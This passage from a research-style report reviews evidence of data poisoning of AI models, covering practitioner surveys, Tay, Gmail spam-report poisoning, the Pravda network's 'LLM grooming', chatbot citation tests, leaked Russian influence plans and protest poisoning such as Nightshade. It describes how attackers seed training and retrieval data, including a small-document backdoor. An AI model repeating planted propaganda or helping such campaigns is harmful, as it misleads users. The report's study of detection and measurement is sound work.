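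One of the two participants gave few details. The other wrote that employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This kind of deliberate mislabelling requires no knowledge of the model and no calculation. Another participant described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had let one family of malware dominate the training data, and the new model performed worse than the old one.

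Two cases among 139 people do not reliably show how common poisoning is. Nobody verified the reports, nine of the 24 descriptions were too vague to classify, and a successful targeted attack could go unnoticed.

In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 71.6% of 271 practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were public. But at least 42% of those with closed data had taken some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from such sources. A company that restricts access to its data can therefore still train on poisoned web pages. Nearly half of all participants also fine-tuned models from other organisations, and these models could have been poisoned through data that the participants never handled.

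Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers. In 13 of them, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three even more. Few practitioners took 10–30% of their data from public sources; many took none, and many others took much more. The comparison also overstates how much data an attacker could alter, because no one person controls every public source that a company uses. The criticism applies less to recent work on language models, where the poisoned share of the training data is often far below 1%.

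### Tay, Gmail and an image search

A recorded case can show that someone tried to poison a model, that their material reached its training data, or that the model learned from it. Most of the early cases show only that someone tried.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting offensive messages. Cinà and colleagues cite Tay as an example of poisoning in practice, since Microsoft had designed it to learn language from its users. Some users clearly wanted to make it misbehave, but it is less clear how much Tay learned from them, because it would also repeat a user's words on request, which requires no change to the model.

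The Gmail case is better evidence of real attackers using a realistic method. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described spammers who tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Anyone with a Gmail account can do this, and Google was well placed to see it. But his description of the attempts does not show how much, if at all, they changed the filter.

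Cinà and colleagues also describe extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labeled "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search. The search did return offensive results. However, a search engine can return a picture because of the words attached to it, without having trained on it. Few genuine pictures would have matched such an unusual phrase, so the false ones had little competition.

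### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

The same uncertainty affects the best-known recent case, the Pravda network. This group of pro-Kremlin websites publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, many of them machine-translated or copied from other outlets. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, called the network's apparent strategy "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories to change what language models say. It inferred this aim partly from the sites' design, which was so awkward for human readers that they seemed unlikely to be the main audience.

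NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the most widely quoted test in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. The chatbots correctly identified the disinformation in 48.2% of answers and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

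The 33% figure is the failure rate on 15 stories that NewsGuard selected because they were false and the network had published them, so it can't be applied to chatbot answers in general, or even to answers about Russia. It also doesn't show how the stories reached the chatbots. NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but many later accounts treated the result as evidence of poisoned training data.

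*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025), a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence of grooming. It attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If someone asks about an invented event, the only pages that mention it may be on the sites where the story originated.

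This is a good reason not to infer successful grooming from a citation, but it does not rule out manipulation. A propagandist can look for data voids, or create one by inventing a story that no serious outlet has any reason to cover, so an answer can result from both a gap in reliable information and a deliberate attempt to fill it.

### Newer measurements

Later tests used different questions and measures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) questioned four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions containing Kremlin messages to the free versions of five chatbots. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, the German broadcaster NDR looked for citations of the Pravda network itself.

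The largest of these tests is the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence's *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), which collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) instead chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, with 128 answers from each on contested or false claims.

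| Test | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | answers that repeated a selected false story | 33% |
| ISD | answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources | almost one-fifth |
| Re:Baltica | chatbots that referred to Kremlin-funded or Kremlin-aligned sources | 4 of 5 |
| NDR | questions for which chatbots cited the Pravda network | 2 of 30 |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | answers that cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states | Russian 34.6%, English 9.8%, Latvian 4.0% |
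| GDI | answers that repeated a contested or false claim | Claude 70%, Mistral 71% |

The 34.6% in Latvia and NewsGuard's 33% measure different things. An answer can cite a Russian ministry accurately. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, although the assistants rarely told users that a source was linked to a state. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile-state citations. Most came from openly Russian state media and institutions, which a simple list of known outlets could identify.

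The language gap also appeared in Sweden, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers about the 2026 election cited hostile-state sources. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how assistants retrieve sources, partly because the figure in Latvia did not rise before the election. But a steady campaign could also produce a steady figure, so the lack of a rise is stronger evidence against a pre-election surge than against manipulation in general. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain the whole pattern.

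GDI's 70% is high partly because of how it chose the questions. It also includes answers that repeated a claim without endorsing it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all the answers on contested or false claims. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the claim as fact.

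American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplies the number of people who use chatbots for news by Ukraine's share of news searches, the average number of prompts per visit and ISD's figure of about 18%. The calculation assumes only one visit per user per month, which could make the total too low. But some of ISD's questions favoured Russia, and these drew more state-linked sources, so 18% could be too high for ordinary users. The estimate is therefore too rough to justify "at least".

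### Telling retrieval from training

These tests mainly show what AI systems retrieve. Many of the assistants tested were search tools, and a link to a page is evidence that the system found the page while answering. Some claims are also too recent to have come from training. Mistral's statement that Russia held Volnoye "as of August 2026" is a likely example.

GDI's test of a possible remedy shows how hard it is to trace a claim to its source. An exclusion list almost entirely removed 191 sites from Claude's search results, reducing the number of matched answers in which they appeared from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the claim in 13 answers with the list, compared with 10 without it. Other pages may have carried the same claim, the model may have learned it in training, or the wording of the question may have encouraged agreement. A sample of 34 is too small to distinguish these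 possibilities.

To test whether a model learned false claims in training, researchers would have to turn off its web access. They could then ask it many times about false claims that the network published before the model's training data ended, and about similar claims published afterwards, which the model could not have read. If it affirmed 30% of the earlier claims and 28% of the later ones, most of its errors would come from guessing or from leading questions. If the figures were 30% and 5%, the model had probably learned many of the earlier claims somewhere in its training data.

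A model that repeats the Pravda network's claims might have learned them elsewhere, because the network copies so much of its material. NDR found that 80% of the sources on its German site were Telegram channels, including those of Russian state media. Translation errors or invented details that appear only on the network's pages would help identify it as the source. The strongest test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without. A developer could do this with small models, although the result might not carry over to much larger ones.

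Differences between languages are weaker evidence of poisoning. Centrum.cz describes a test in which Ihor Samokhodskyi asked several chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation. The Chinese model DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers. A model could learn those terms from ordinary Russian-language text without anyone trying to poison it. Yandex's chatbot Alice wrote a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before showing it to the user, which suggests a filter on its output.

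The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not show whether the Pravda network, which publishes thousands of articles a day, can make a model learn false claims in training. Unlike a rare trigger, a false claim about a well-known event must compete with everything else in the training data about that event. False claims about topics with little other coverage, known as data voids, would face less competition, so they are the ones most worth testing without retrieval.

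### Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency

Evidence of intent has become stronger. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, UK and EU sanctions for influence operations. In her account, the plans include Wikipedia clones, fake think tanks and reference sites built for AI companies to scrape into training data. One proposal was a Wikipedia-style site with fabricated criminal allegations against Armenia's prime minister. Another operation, aimed at Germany, involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems.

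If someone built these sites so that models would train on them, that was attempted poisoning, even if it never worked. But a quota measures what the agency intended to produce, and a contractor that depends on state funding has reason to present its work as effective. The plans don't show how many pages entered a training set or changed a model. Lautman calls the operations' effectiveness an open question and notes that recent investigations found fewer direct citations of the Pravda network than the earliest ones did.

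She also treats some errors as part of the campaign without showing the connection. Three chatbots drew maps that coloured Crimea as Russian, and one suggested reason is that Natural Earth, a widely used map database, lists Crimea under Russian sovereignty. That entry could well have influenced the maps, but calling it poisoning would require evidence that somebody chose it in order to change what models learn.

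### Poisoning as protest

Other people poison data openly. Artists use Nightshade on their own pictures, although the download figures don't show how many altered pictures reached a training set. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a broader movement to feed models bad information until they become less useful. The Poison Fountain project of 2026, part of this movement, asks website owners to serve corrupted material to AI crawlers.

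Supporters of data poisoning hope that making models less reliable will discourage companies from scraping creative work or building ever larger systems. Their argument is strongest when artists alter their own pictures. People can still enjoy the pictures, and a company can avoid the damage by not training on them. This gives some leverage to artists who have no other practical way to refuse. The case for spreading false text is weaker because people may read and believe it, and it may harm someone who had no part in the scraping.

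TechRadar objects that a data poisoning protest against a large AI company could do more damage to a smaller developer and its users. Large AI companies filter their data extensively, while systems for hospitals, banks or government agencies may rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article gives no documented case of this harm, so it is a prediction, as is the hoped-for effect on AI companies.

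The experiments also suggest that poisoning is unlikely to achieve what the protesters want. General damage to a language model depends on the share of its data that is poisoned, so making a large model useless would probably take an enormous amount of bad text. A small amount is more likely to cause a narrow fault, if it has any effect. This might do little to discourage the company but could seriously harm a user who relied on a wrong answer.

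### Evidence about frontier models

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, provides the closest evidence on whether propaganda has entered training data. DFRLab audited Common Crawl, an archive from which many developers take text, and found content from the Pravda network there, along with further signs that language models had ingested such material. A developer's filters could still remove the network's pages, and a model could train on those that remain without adopting their claims.

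None of these cases confirms that an outsider has changed a frontier model, one of the most capable systems of its time, by poisoning its pretraining data. Confirmation would be difficult because the companies that build these models rarely publish the data, and a backdoor would stay hidden until someone used the trigger. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak reassurance about backdoors. Propaganda is easier to investigate because it is meant to affect ordinary answers. Outsiders can test for this effect if the developer lets them use the model without web search, but they would still need the developer's records to know which pages the model was trained on.
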